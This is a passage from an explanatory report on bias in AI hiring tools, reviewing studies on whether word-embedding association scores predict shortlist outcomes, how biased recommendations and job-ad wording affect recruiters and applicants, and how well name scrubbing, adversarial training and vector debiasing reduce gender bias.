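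In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore took the words for the association test from the data used to test each application. For the pronoun task, these were the task's stereotypically male and female occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". They then created 45 sets of vectors with different levels of bias, much as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had done.

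The table shows the rank correlations between the association test's effect size and the application's bias. Each range covers both methods of learning vectors and several measures of the application's performance.

| Application | Words taken from the application's data | Standard word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Linking pronouns to occupations | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, compared by gender of target | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
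| Hate speech, compared by dialect of writer | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Matching the words made a large difference in the pronoun task but little in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because the pronoun task links one word to another, as the association test does. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole message, and a hateful word does not always make it hate speech.

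If this explanation is right, the association test should predict the results of some hiring tools better than others. A search that matches a short job title with other job titles, such as the Spanish search for "abogada" described earlier, resembles the pronoun task, so a test on the words themselves might predict its results well. The test might be less accurate for a tool that compares whole résumés with whole job descriptions, which is more like the hate speech detector. Neither study tested this prediction.

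The high correlations should also be interpreted cautiously, for two reasons. First, Katô and Miyao deliberately varied the bias in their vectors widely on the same words they later measured, which makes a correlation easier to find. An employer choosing between two ordinary products would probably see a much smaller difference in scores. Second, even when the association score was zero, the pronoun software did worse on sentences that broke the stereotype, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. A developer who relied on the association score would have missed this gap.

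### Whether a stereotype survives further training

Developers often take a language model trained on general text and train it further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether stereotypes from the general text carry over into the finished application in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the same collection of online biographies as De-Arteaga and colleagues, with the pronouns removed.

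The intrinsic score measured how strongly RoBERTa preferred "she" or "he" in sentences such as "he works as a surgeon". The extrinsic score was the model's true positive rate for women divided by its rate for men, after it was fine-tuned to recognise occupations.

The researchers then changed the model before fine-tuning it. One method removed the part of each vector that carried gender, at various strengths. This reduced the model's pronoun preferences as intended but had almost no effect on the finished classifier, which at every strength was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. They also replaced the weights RoBERTa had learned from general text with random numbers. The classifier's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but its gender gaps across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the normal version.

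In the unmodified model, the two scores had a correlation of 0.43. Steed and colleagues attribute this to the general text and the biographies coming from the same culture and containing similar stereotypes. That explanation is better than the one an auditor might have reached, that the stereotypes in RoBERTa caused the gaps in the classifier. In their statistical analysis, the make-up of the biographies accounted for most of the relationship. A 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of true positive rates, while a large reduction in the model's pronoun preference was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

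Yet giving each occupation equal numbers of men's and women's biographies hardly changed the gaps. Women's share of an occupation seems to reflect something else in the biographies, perhaps how people write about women in that job, which balancing the numbers doesn't change.

Steed and colleagues also found a case where the earlier training mattered. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect abusive comments after deleting every comment that mentioned certain groups. The model still treated the word "gay" as abusive, while a model without the earlier training did not. Fine-tuning may leave old associations in place when the new data contain nothing about a group. A company that has had few applicants from a group could face this problem.

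*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more encouraging results for corrections made before fine-tuning. The researchers trained a model on one task with a penalty for biased answers, then fine-tuned it on another without the penalty, and reported that the reduction in bias could carry over. Their tasks included recognising occupations from biographies. The two studies are compatible, because training a model to give less biased answers changes more of the model than removing one part of its vectors does.

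These results apply most directly to companies that train a model on their own recruitment records, as ManpowerGroup did. Their records are probably a better place to look for bias than the original model. Other employers use an embedding model without fine-tuning it and rank résumés by cosine similarity. The vectors then affect the ranking directly, because there is no later training that could overwrite a stereotype.

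### Associations and decisions in the same chat model

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested both associations and decisions in chat models. Their preprint on the same experiments, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), covers eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 21 stereotypes.

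Companies rarely let outsiders see a chat model's vectors, so the researchers put the association test into a prompt. They gave the model a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and told it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is the share of family words paired with Julia, plus the share of office words paired with Ben, minus 1. If every pairing matches the stereotype, the score is 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1. If the model pairs Julia with three of the seven family words and Ben with six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29.

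In the matching decision test, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then chose one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead a workshop on management. In a test closer to hiring, it wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. It had shown little or no bias on three standard tests with more explicit questions about groups.

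To test whether associations predicted decisions, Bai and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-4 an association task and a decision task in the same prompt. The odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high at an association score of 1 as at a score of 0. If the model had a 50% chance of making a stereotyped decision at a score of 0, it would have a 73% chance at a score of 1. A score based on vectors from a separate OpenAI embedding model predicted the decisions less well.

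This is the best evidence here that an association score can predict decisions about people, but the design favoured that result. GPT-4 had just written out its word pairs when it made each decision, so it may simply have continued the pattern. An employer's prompt would not contain such a list. The researchers also designed each decision around a stereotype and forced the model to give one option to each person.

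GPT-4 was less biased when asked about one person at a time rather than asked to compare two. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%. Preferences that affect a forced choice between two people may therefore have little effect on the yes-or-no screening in the larger hiring tests described earlier.

The scores also did not match in some of the 21 cases. On average across the models, Asian and Hispanic names produced no stereotyped associations, yet the models made biased decisions about people with those names. For body weight and Buddhism, the models showed biased associations but no significant bias in decisions. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but bias in decisions was unrelated to size. An employer who chose the model with the lowest association score would not necessarily get the one with the fairest decisions.

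Newer chat models still produce stereotyped associations. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked openly, but on an association test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers can reduce implicit bias, though not uniformly. An association score from a model with reasoning switched off may therefore poorly describe a screening tool that uses reasoning.

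An association score would also miss any bias that a model acquires after the test. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new social biases as they explore their options.

### Average scores and shortlists

An auditor can have a model score real or invented candidates and compare the groups' average scores, without measuring word associations. The gap between these averages is much closer to a hiring decision than anything calculated from word vectors. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tests whether this gap predicts who is selected.

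The study used ten chat models of various sizes, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. The résumé screening test used four job descriptions from Bloomberg's investigation and, for each job, six résumés of high, medium or low quality written by GPT-3.5. Names added to the résumés suggested one of eight groups, such as Asian women or White men. Each model read one résumé at a time and judged whether the candidate was a good fit. The candidate's score was the probability the model gave to "yes" rather than "no".

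The researchers then simulated 1,800 rounds of selection. Each round had eight candidates, one from each group, and the highest scorers got the available places. In a second task, the models graded English essays from 1 to 5, and the writers with the highest grades were selected. The essays were written by students from ten Asian countries or regions and by native speakers.

Cyberey and colleagues measured the results of the selection in two ways. The demographic parity gap is the selection gap under another name:

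parity gap = (share of group A selected) − (share of group B selected)

The equal opportunity gap counts only qualified people:

opportunity gap = (share of A's qualified candidates selected) − (share of B's qualified candidates selected)

They compared these gaps with four bias scores. Besides the average score gap, two of the scores measured how far apart the groups' whole distributions of scores were. The fourth, rank-biserial correlation, ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. It takes every possible pair of one candidate from group A and one from group B, and calculates

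rank-biserial correlation = (share of pairs in which A scores higher) − (share of pairs in which B scores higher)

It is 1 if every candidate in A outscores every candidate in B, and −1 if the reverse is true. The table shows how well each bias score predicted the gaps in selection, where 1 is a perfect correlation. "ns" means the correlation was not significant at the 1% level.

| Bias score | Résumés: parity gap | Résumés: opportunity gap | Essays: parity gap | Essays: opportunity gap |
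|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 (ns) | −0.02 (ns) | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 (ns) | −0.06 (ns) | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 (ns) |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average score gap predicted selection well for essays but hardly at all for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the scores' distributions explain the difference. The essay grades were distributed fairly symmetrically, while the résumé scores had a long tail of very low values. A few very low scores can lower a group's average without affecting its best candidates, who compete for places.

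The average score gap correlated only weakly with the parity gap in résumé screening, however many places were available. The correlation stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the researchers raised the number of places from one to five out of eight. The average also often ranked more biased models as fairer, so an employer who used it to choose a model could have picked a worse one. Every score except rank-biserial correlation understated the disadvantage of White women. Average scores also did not match shortlists in the résumé-ranking test by Wilson and Caliskan described earlier.

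### Two shortlists worked by hand

A small example shows how averages can mislead. Suppose three candidates from each of two groups apply for two places:

- **Group A:** 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1
- **Group B:** 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5

Both groups average 0.5, so the average score gap is zero. But both places go to group A, so the selection rates are 2/3 for A and 0 for B, a parity gap of 2/3. If the only qualified candidates were the two selected and two in group B, the opportunity gap would be 1, the largest possible, because the tool selected every qualified person in A and none in B.

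Rank-biserial correlation does better, correctly showing an advantage for group A. Of the nine possible pairs with one candidate from each group, A wins six, because each of its two candidates with 0.7 outscores all three people in group B. B wins the other three, so the correlation is 6/9 − 3/9 = +1/3.

Now suppose there is only one place, and the scores are:

- **Group A:** 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4
- **Group B:** 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6

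The averages are equal again, at 0.6. Group A's best candidate wins all three of its pairs, and its other two candidates lose all six of theirs, so the rank-biserial correlation is 3/9 − 6/9 = −1/3. The negative value suggests an advantage for group B, but the only place goes to group A, so the parity gap is +1/3.

With four places instead of one, the same scores would select one person from A and all three from B. The parity gap would be −2/3, and rank-biserial correlation would have the right sign. This measure summarises the whole ranking, while a shortlist depends only on who ranks above the cut-off. Its high correlations in the experiment are good evidence that it usually works for similar pools, but it can still be wrong for a particular job.

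An auditor often doesn't need rank-biserial correlation as a substitute for the selection gap, because anyone with the individual scores to calculate it can also sort them, apply the employer's cut-off and count who is selected. The correlation is more useful when the employer hasn't decided how many people to interview, although even then the auditor could calculate the selection gap for several likely numbers.

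### What a score on the vectors can support

If the word lists are sound, a high association score is evidence that the vectors connect a group with a trait, which supports a claim about representation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend such scores for studying bias in human writing, and Steed and colleagues regard stereotypes in a model as harmful even if they never affect a later decision.

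For hiring, the same score is a reason to run a test, and it can help an employer choose which groups and jobs to test first. The employer can't use it to predict how many people will lose interviews, or even which group will. A résumé's position depends on the job description, the rest of its text, any further training of the model, the competing candidates and the cut-off, and an association score measures none of these.

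A low bias score also doesn't prove that a system is fair. The pronoun software was still biased when the association score was zero, and RoBERTa's gap for surgeons remained after gender was removed from its vectors. A vendor's report that its vectors pass an association test is therefore weak evidence that its shortlists are fair.

A bias score supports a stronger inference about who is selected when the test more closely matches how the employer uses the tool. The test words should match the groups and jobs in question, and the auditor should test the model after any fine-tuning, with the employer's settings. If the auditor also replaces the word lists with real résumés and job descriptions, the intrinsic test is almost a ranking test.

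None of these studies altered a stereotype in the vectors of a résumé search tool and recorded how the shortlists changed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered the vectors but studied pronouns and hate speech. Bai and colleagues studied decisions about people but did not change the model's associations. Cyberey and colleagues studied shortlists but started from the model's decisions about candidates rather than the associations behind them. Stereotyped vectors could plausibly cause candidates to lose interviews in simple search tools, which rank résumés by similarity, but an association score can't establish that they do.

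## How stereotyped output affects the people who hire and apply

Stereotyped output can keep people out of jobs even if the system never selects anyone. A recruiter who sees many pages of male engineers may come to expect a man and then choose one. A woman who sees the same pages, or an advertisement whose wording suggests a male workforce, may decide not to apply. Crawford's claim about root causes could be true in this way even if no stereotype in the vectors changed a ranking.

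Experiments support each step of this route, but most of them tested one step at a time, with volunteers who answered within minutes of seeing the material. In the largest record of real recruiting, which covers 27 months, recruiters contacted a more balanced mix of men and women than the software recommended.

### From search pages to hiring choices

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested whether pictures affect beliefs and whether those beliefs then affect a hiring choice. To find realistic proportions of men and women, they searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 52 countries. Searches in countries with more gender inequality tended to return more pictures of men. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, and about 50% in Iceland and Finland.

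The researchers then showed 130 people in the United States search pages for four jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). For each job, the page showed either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of each. Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job and more likely to be hired for it. Finally, they saw pictures of one man and one woman and chose whom to hire.

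| Share of answers naming a woman | After pages with 90% men | After balanced pages |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to do the job | 31% | 58% |
| More likely to be hired | 27% | 56% |
| Participant's own choice | 39% | 64% |

The first row comes directly from the paper, and the other two are calculated from its test statistics. A difference of 25 percentage points in hiring choices is large for the effect of looking once at a page of pictures. In another experiment with 128 people, pages showing mostly women raised the share of women hired by about 33 percentage points compared with pages showing mostly men.

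Participants already believed that these jobs belong to men before they saw any pictures. The mostly male pages left that belief almost unchanged, while the balanced pages reversed it. Stereotyped output may therefore do much of its harm by confirming what people already assume. Vlasceanu and Amodio did not ask participants to make a hiring choice before showing them the pictures, so the experiment can't show how much the male pages lowered women's chances and how much the balanced pages raised them.

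In their statistical analysis, the change in belief accounts for 66% of the effect on hiring, with a margin of error from 47% to 92%. But participants had stated their belief shortly before choosing, so some may have wanted their choice to match it.

The choice was also unusually easy to influence, because Vlasceanu and Amodio picked obscure jobs so that participants would have few existing ideas about them. A recruiter usually knows the job and has a résumé to read. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that the effect could build up with repeated exposure, but they measured it only immediately after one exposure.

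### Familiar jobs, and pictures compared with text

People's beliefs about familiar jobs seem harder to change. *Representativeness and face-ism*, an article on gender bias in image search, cites a 2015 finding that image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%.

Hiring software works mainly with text, so it matters whether text has the same effect as pictures. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) measured the gender lean of 3,495 occupations and social roles in the top 100 Google images for each and in word vectors trained on Google News. On a scale from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male), the images averaged 0.14 and the text 0.03. For 685 occupations that they could match to US employment figures, the averages were 0.15 for images, 0.08 for the actual workforce and about zero for text.

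These text figures depend partly on how the researchers scaled the scores. The most female word in the vectors originally scored −0.42 and the most male word 0.33, and the researchers rescaled each side so that these scores became −1 and 1. They report that other scaling methods gave the same overall result.

They also ran an experiment with 423 people chosen to represent the US population. In one group, each person used Google to find pictures of 22 occupations. A second group looked for text descriptions of occupations in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with men or women.

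The picture group's associations were 0.06 stronger than those of the other two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The text group barely differed from the control group (0.001). This is evidence against the idea that any text about an occupation strengthens stereotypes. One likely reason is that a news article can describe a doctor's work without mentioning gender, while a photograph of a doctor usually shows it. Among participants whose descriptions revealed a gender, the average strength was 0.41 for pictures and 0.35 for text.

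The researchers gave participants an Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task described earlier, to measure how closely they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days after the session, only the picture group still showed a significantly stronger link than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, because scores on the test were less stable than people's stated beliefs. The experiment did not include a hiring decision.

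### Women shown as younger than men

Stereotypes can concern a person's experience as well as their suitability for a particular job. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women consistently looked younger than men. In photographs on the film site IMDb, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

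Language models showed the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the more strongly a role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with age (a correlation of 0.87).

In an experiment with 459 people, one group searched for and picked pictures of occupations, then estimated the average age of people in each job. Participants who picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than those of a control group that saw no such pictures, and those who picked a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. But because participants chose the pictures themselves, those who picked women may already have thought differently about the job.

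This experiment provides weaker evidence about hiring. The control group named the ideal age for a new employee in each of the 54 occupations, and the age was lower for occupations they associated with women (a correlation of 0.58). These participants had seen no pictures of the occupations, so the correlation can't show that searching changed whom anyone would hire.

The same researchers tested whether ChatGPT would assume that women are younger and rate them lower as a result. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for the 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience.

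The model then scored these résumés, and several thousand others it had written, from 1 to 100. It gave higher scores to older applicants, and older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

The effect on scores was small. With occupation and name held constant, each year of age added about 0.04 points, so the 1.6-year gap would lower a woman's score by about 0.06 points out of 100. An extra year also raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, which adds up to just over one point across 30 years. A real applicant would also supply her own dates, though the false assumption would matter more if she gave the chatbot few details and accepted the career it invented.

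### When people see a biased recommendation

Employers often have a person make the final choice, partly so that someone can correct the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people actually correct it, analysing 1,526 decisions by 528 participants recruited online in the United States. Few were likely to be professional recruiters, although many had some experience of hiring or managing people.

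Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified: two were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. All the candidates had men's names, and the résumés also signalled race through membership of student and cultural associations.

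Some of the simulated recommendations were balanced, and some favoured only one racial group. Others had a moderate bias, which the researchers based on rankings by the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested. Because participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, they had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often White candidates were the majority.

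| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| The other group only | 9% | 14% |

When the software was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its preferences. Participants followed the bias in both directions, including when it contradicted common stereotypes about race and status.

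The 90% figure does not mean that White candidates got 90% of the interviews. If White candidates are the majority in 90.4% of choices, the selection rates are

White: (2 × 0.904 + 1 × 0.096) / 2 = 0.95

Other group: (1 × 0.904 + 2 × 0.096) / 2 = 0.55

This gives an impact ratio of 0.58. The lowest ratio the design allowed was 0.5, because at least one candidate from each group always got an interview.

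The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters follow AI advice. The researchers matched the four qualified candidates on quality, so participants had little reason to overrule the software. The researchers cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI when the task was easy, and choosing between clearly unequal candidates might be easier.

The recommendations also differed from a page of stereotyped pictures. They indicated whom to choose without describing the group, and participants could follow them without changing their beliefs. The experiment is good evidence that a person may pass on an allocational harm that begins in the software, but it does little to show that a representational harm caused the choice.

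### What weakened the effect

Some participants took an Implicit Association Test on race and status before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first made less stereotyped choices. For example, their preference for Black candidates for well-paid jobs was 13% higher, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The change depended on the status of the job and not clearly on the AI's advice, so the test may have made people less inclined to stereotype without making them more willing to overrule the software.

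Distrusting the software only partly protected participants from its bias. When the recommendations for well-paid jobs included no White candidates, participants who called the advice poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when an extreme bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias more easily, and Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

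In exploratory comparisons between participants, hiring experience, knowledge of AI in hiring and association test scores did not help predict who would follow the advice.

### Recruiters at a Danish job site

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check this list and then search for more people, or skip it and search on their own. The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 and about 1.35 million contacts recruiters made with candidates.

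The table shows the impact ratio for women with each method. Men had the higher rate in every row.

| Source of candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software's top choices, without a recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| Their contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| Their contacts from later searches | 0.88 |

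The first row is hypothetical, because a recruiter always made the final choice. It assumes that the software contacted as many people for each job as the recruiter did.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produced the fairest lists. There is fairly strong evidence that recruiters improved on the software, because for the same vacancies the ratio rose from 0.71 in the software's top choices to 0.85 among the people contacted. The evidence that checking the list made recruiters fairer is weaker, because they chose which lists to check, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. By a rough calculation, the software's ratio was about 0.68 for the vacancies where recruiters skipped the list, so the type of job could explain much of the difference between 0.81 for those vacancies and 0.85 where they checked it.

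These results do not contradict the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Jobindex recruiters chose around 20 people from a long list and could search the whole database, so they had many ways to depart from the software's choices. Their search results also hid names, photographs and gender, whereas the résumés in the experiment made race obvious. The recruiters could still pick up clues from a candidate's career, but they could not count the women on a shortlist and add more.

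The ratios compare women and men across all available CVs, not only those of people qualified for each job, so they could fall below 1 partly because more vacancies were in fields where men work. That can't be the whole explanation, since women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories.

Being contacted about a vacancy is a real opportunity, but Jobindex does not know who was hired. The study did not measure recruiters' beliefs, so its 27 months of data can't show whether the software's lists changed their views of women.

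### The wording of job advertisements

Employers can also lose applicants before any screening begins. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) coded the language of more than 4,000 advertisements. Those for male-dominated fields used more words associated with male stereotypes, such as "leader", "competitive" and "dominant", than those for female-dominated fields. Words associated with female stereotypes, such as "support" and "understand", were about equally common in both.

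The researchers then wrote advertisements that described jobs in more masculine or more feminine terms. The same duty might be worded as "analyze markets to determine appropriate selling prices" in the more masculine version, for instance, and as "understanding markets to establish appropriate selling prices" in the more feminine one. When the wording was more masculine, participants thought that more men worked in the occupation, and women found the job less appealing.

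Women's sense of whether they would belong helped explain the drop in appeal, but their view of their own skills did not. This fits well with the proposed route from representation to opportunity, because the wording changed what women inferred about the workforce. Participants seem not to have noticed the wording's effect, since Kay said that none of them mentioned gendered language when asked why they disliked a job.

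*Institutional-level Contributors to Inequality*, Gaucher's thesis on the same research, adds that men preferred the jobs with masculine wording. An employer who used such wording could therefore attract more men and deter women.

In these experiments, 257 undergraduates in Canada rated invented advertisements but did not apply for jobs, so the results can't show how many applicants an employer would lose. A woman who needs work might still apply for a job she finds less appealing.

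People wrote the advertisements in this research, but employers can now ask a language model to draft them. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) compared advertisements from both sources. The researchers chose 15 jobs: the five GPT-3 associated most with men, the five it associated most with women, and five neutral ones. They collected 85 live advertisements for each job from a British website, had GPT-3 write others, and measured bias and realism. This comparison can show whether a model's wording is more gendered than an employer's, but finding out whether the wording changes who applies would require a test with job seekers.

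Masculine wording can also affect how a model judges the women who do apply. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), chat models acting as recruiters rated how well jobs suited different candidates. The models gave women lower scores when the advertisement used words associated with male stereotypes. The effect was significant for all the models together and for DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi 3 individually.

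When the models played female job seekers instead, the wording had a negligible effect on their responses. The researchers suggest that safety training suppresses openly stereotyped preferences more than subtle judgements about other people. The women in Gaucher's experiments did respond to the wording, so an employer who tested an advertisement by asking a chat model to pose as a female applicant could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

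## What removing names, debiasing vectors and re-ranking each repair

Employers and developers can try to repair a hiring tool by deleting names and pronouns from the résumés, changing the vectors, editing the chat model that makes the decision, or reordering the finished list. A repair to one part may not fix another. If two résumés differ only in the names John and Mary, deleting the names gives both the same score but leaves any stereotype in the vectors unchanged. A developer can also reduce a stereotype in the vectors without changing who gets an interview.

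### Deleting names and pronouns

Real résumés also contain proxies for gender, so a model may still be able to tell men from women after names are removed. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, the test of nine embedding models mentioned earlier, Farnaz Faramarzi Lighvan and Lynn Houthuys measured how much gender information remains.

The researchers used 24,000 synthetic candidate profiles, split evenly between men and women. Each had a short biography and structured facts such as education and experience. For each embedding model, they trained a classifier to predict gender from the structured facts and the biography's vector. These classifiers were right for 97% to 99.5% of candidates with complete biographies, and for 74.5% to 80.2% with versions that left out names, pronouns and titles. Guessing would be right half the time. The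 classifier in *Bias in Bios* was less accurate on its scrubbed biographies, but still better than guessing.

Scrubbing therefore removes much, but not all, of the gender information. It also can't help candidates who drop off a shortlist because of a typing error or a line break, as happened in tests by Seshadri and colleagues.

### Training a scorer against a gender classifier

If the text still reveals gender, a developer can train the scoring software not to use it. A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, and the gradient shows which way to adjust each one. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys built a network whose shared layers fed two outputs, one predicting the candidate's score and the other predicting gender. They reversed the sign of the gradient from the gender output before it reached the shared layers. The two parts of the network then worked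 against each other:

- **The gender output** learned to reduce *L*(gender), its error in predicting gender.
- **The shared layers** learned to reduce *L*(score) − λ × *L*(gender), so they gained by making gender harder to predict.

In this method, called adversarial training, λ sets the weight of the second aim. Here the training changed only the network that turned vectors into scores, not the embedding model.

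The dataset has two suitability scores for each candidate, one unbiased and one deliberately biased by gender. The researchers trained the models on the biased scores, because an employer's past records would rarely include unbiased ones. They compared each model's top 100 test candidates with the top 100 by unbiased score, who were 51 women and 49 men. The table shows the range across the nine embedding models, with the published ratios converted into numbers of people.

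| Biographies and training | Places won by the smaller gender group | Qualified women found (of 51) | Qualified men found (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no adversary | 19–25 | 18–24 | 44–48 |
| Original, adversarial | 26–41 | 25–35 | 42–47 |
| Scrubbed, no adversary | 40–48 | 31–36 | 38–42 |
| Scrubbed, adversarial | 39–47 | 32–38 | 41–45 |

Without adversarial training or text scrubbing, women got at most a quarter of the places. Adversarial training helped with every embedding model, but scrubbing the text generally helped more. Using both had mixed results. Adding adversarial training to scrubbed text reduced the smaller group's places from 48 to 40 with OpenAI's smaller embedding model, but raised them from 40 to 47 with MiniLM. Under every treatment, every model found a larger share of the qualified men than of the qualified women.

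The amount of gender information left in the vectors poorly predicted how gender-balanced the shortlist would be. On scrubbed text, gender could be predicted more accurately from the vectors of OpenAI's larger model than from those of the other eight models, yet without adversarial training it produced the second most balanced top 100. MiniLM's vectors allowed some of the least accurate predictions, but its top 100 was the least balanced. Checking the gender balance of the people selected is therefore more reliable for an employer than testing how well gender can be predicted from the vectors.

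These results are good evidence that both remedies can reduce an allocational harm that a tool learns from biased records. The improvement may be a different size in real hiring, because the profiles were synthetic and their scores were deliberately biased. Neither remedy changes what the embedding model associates with women or men, so any representational harm in the vectors remains.

### Neutralising and equalising word vectors

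Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove the stereotype itself. Their method has two steps, and the first, neutralising, applies to words that ought to have no gender, such as "nurse". For a word vector *w* of length 1 and the gender direction *g*, also of length 1, the new vector is

*w*′ = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / |*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*|

The product *w* · *g* measures how far the word's vector points along the gender direction. The formula subtracts that part and then scales the rest back to length 1. In the earlier example with John and Mary, neutralising would move the job description from (0.96, 0.28) to (1, 0), which would give both candidates the same score.

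The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It makes the two words identical except along the gender direction, where it places them equally far on opposite sides of neutral. A neutralised word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both. Equalising can remove useful distinctions, such as the use of "grandfather", but not "grandmother", as a verb in phrases like "to grandfather a regulation".

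A developer also has to decide which words should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to choose 218 words, such as "mother" and "queen", then trained a classifier that brought the total to 6,449 in a vocabulary of 3 million.

To test the result, they generated 150 analogies based on "she" and "he". Crowd workers judged that 19% of the analogies reflected a gender stereotype before the changes and 6% did afterwards. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to…" with "nurse", and the new ones with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

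Some people object that biased vectors merely reflect a biased society, and that we should fix society instead. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that software should at least not amplify the bias. They accept that the original vectors might contain useful statistics for some purposes, but recommend using debiased vectors wherever possible.

### The stereotypes that remain

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that this method mostly hides gender bias. They took the 500 words that leaned most male in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most female, excluding words that are gendered by definition. An algorithm then sorted these words into two clusters using only the neutralised vectors. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before neutralising.

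In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original gender lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after debiasing, compared with 98.3% before. Another method, which tries to keep gender out of the vectors during training, hid gender better in the clustering test (85.6% accuracy) but worse in this one (96.5%).

Neutralising changes a word's relation to "he" and "she" but mostly preserves its relations to other words. After neutralising, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed this indirect bias and reported that "receptionist" moved away from "softball" after their changes. Gonen and Goldberg show that such improvements did not remove the general pattern.

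Some of the clustering probably reflects subject matter. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning ones included "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm could partly separate the groups by putting sport on one side. This matters less for hiring, because a tool trained on biased decisions could use the clusters as a proxy for gender whether or not they reflect subject matter. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men in this way.

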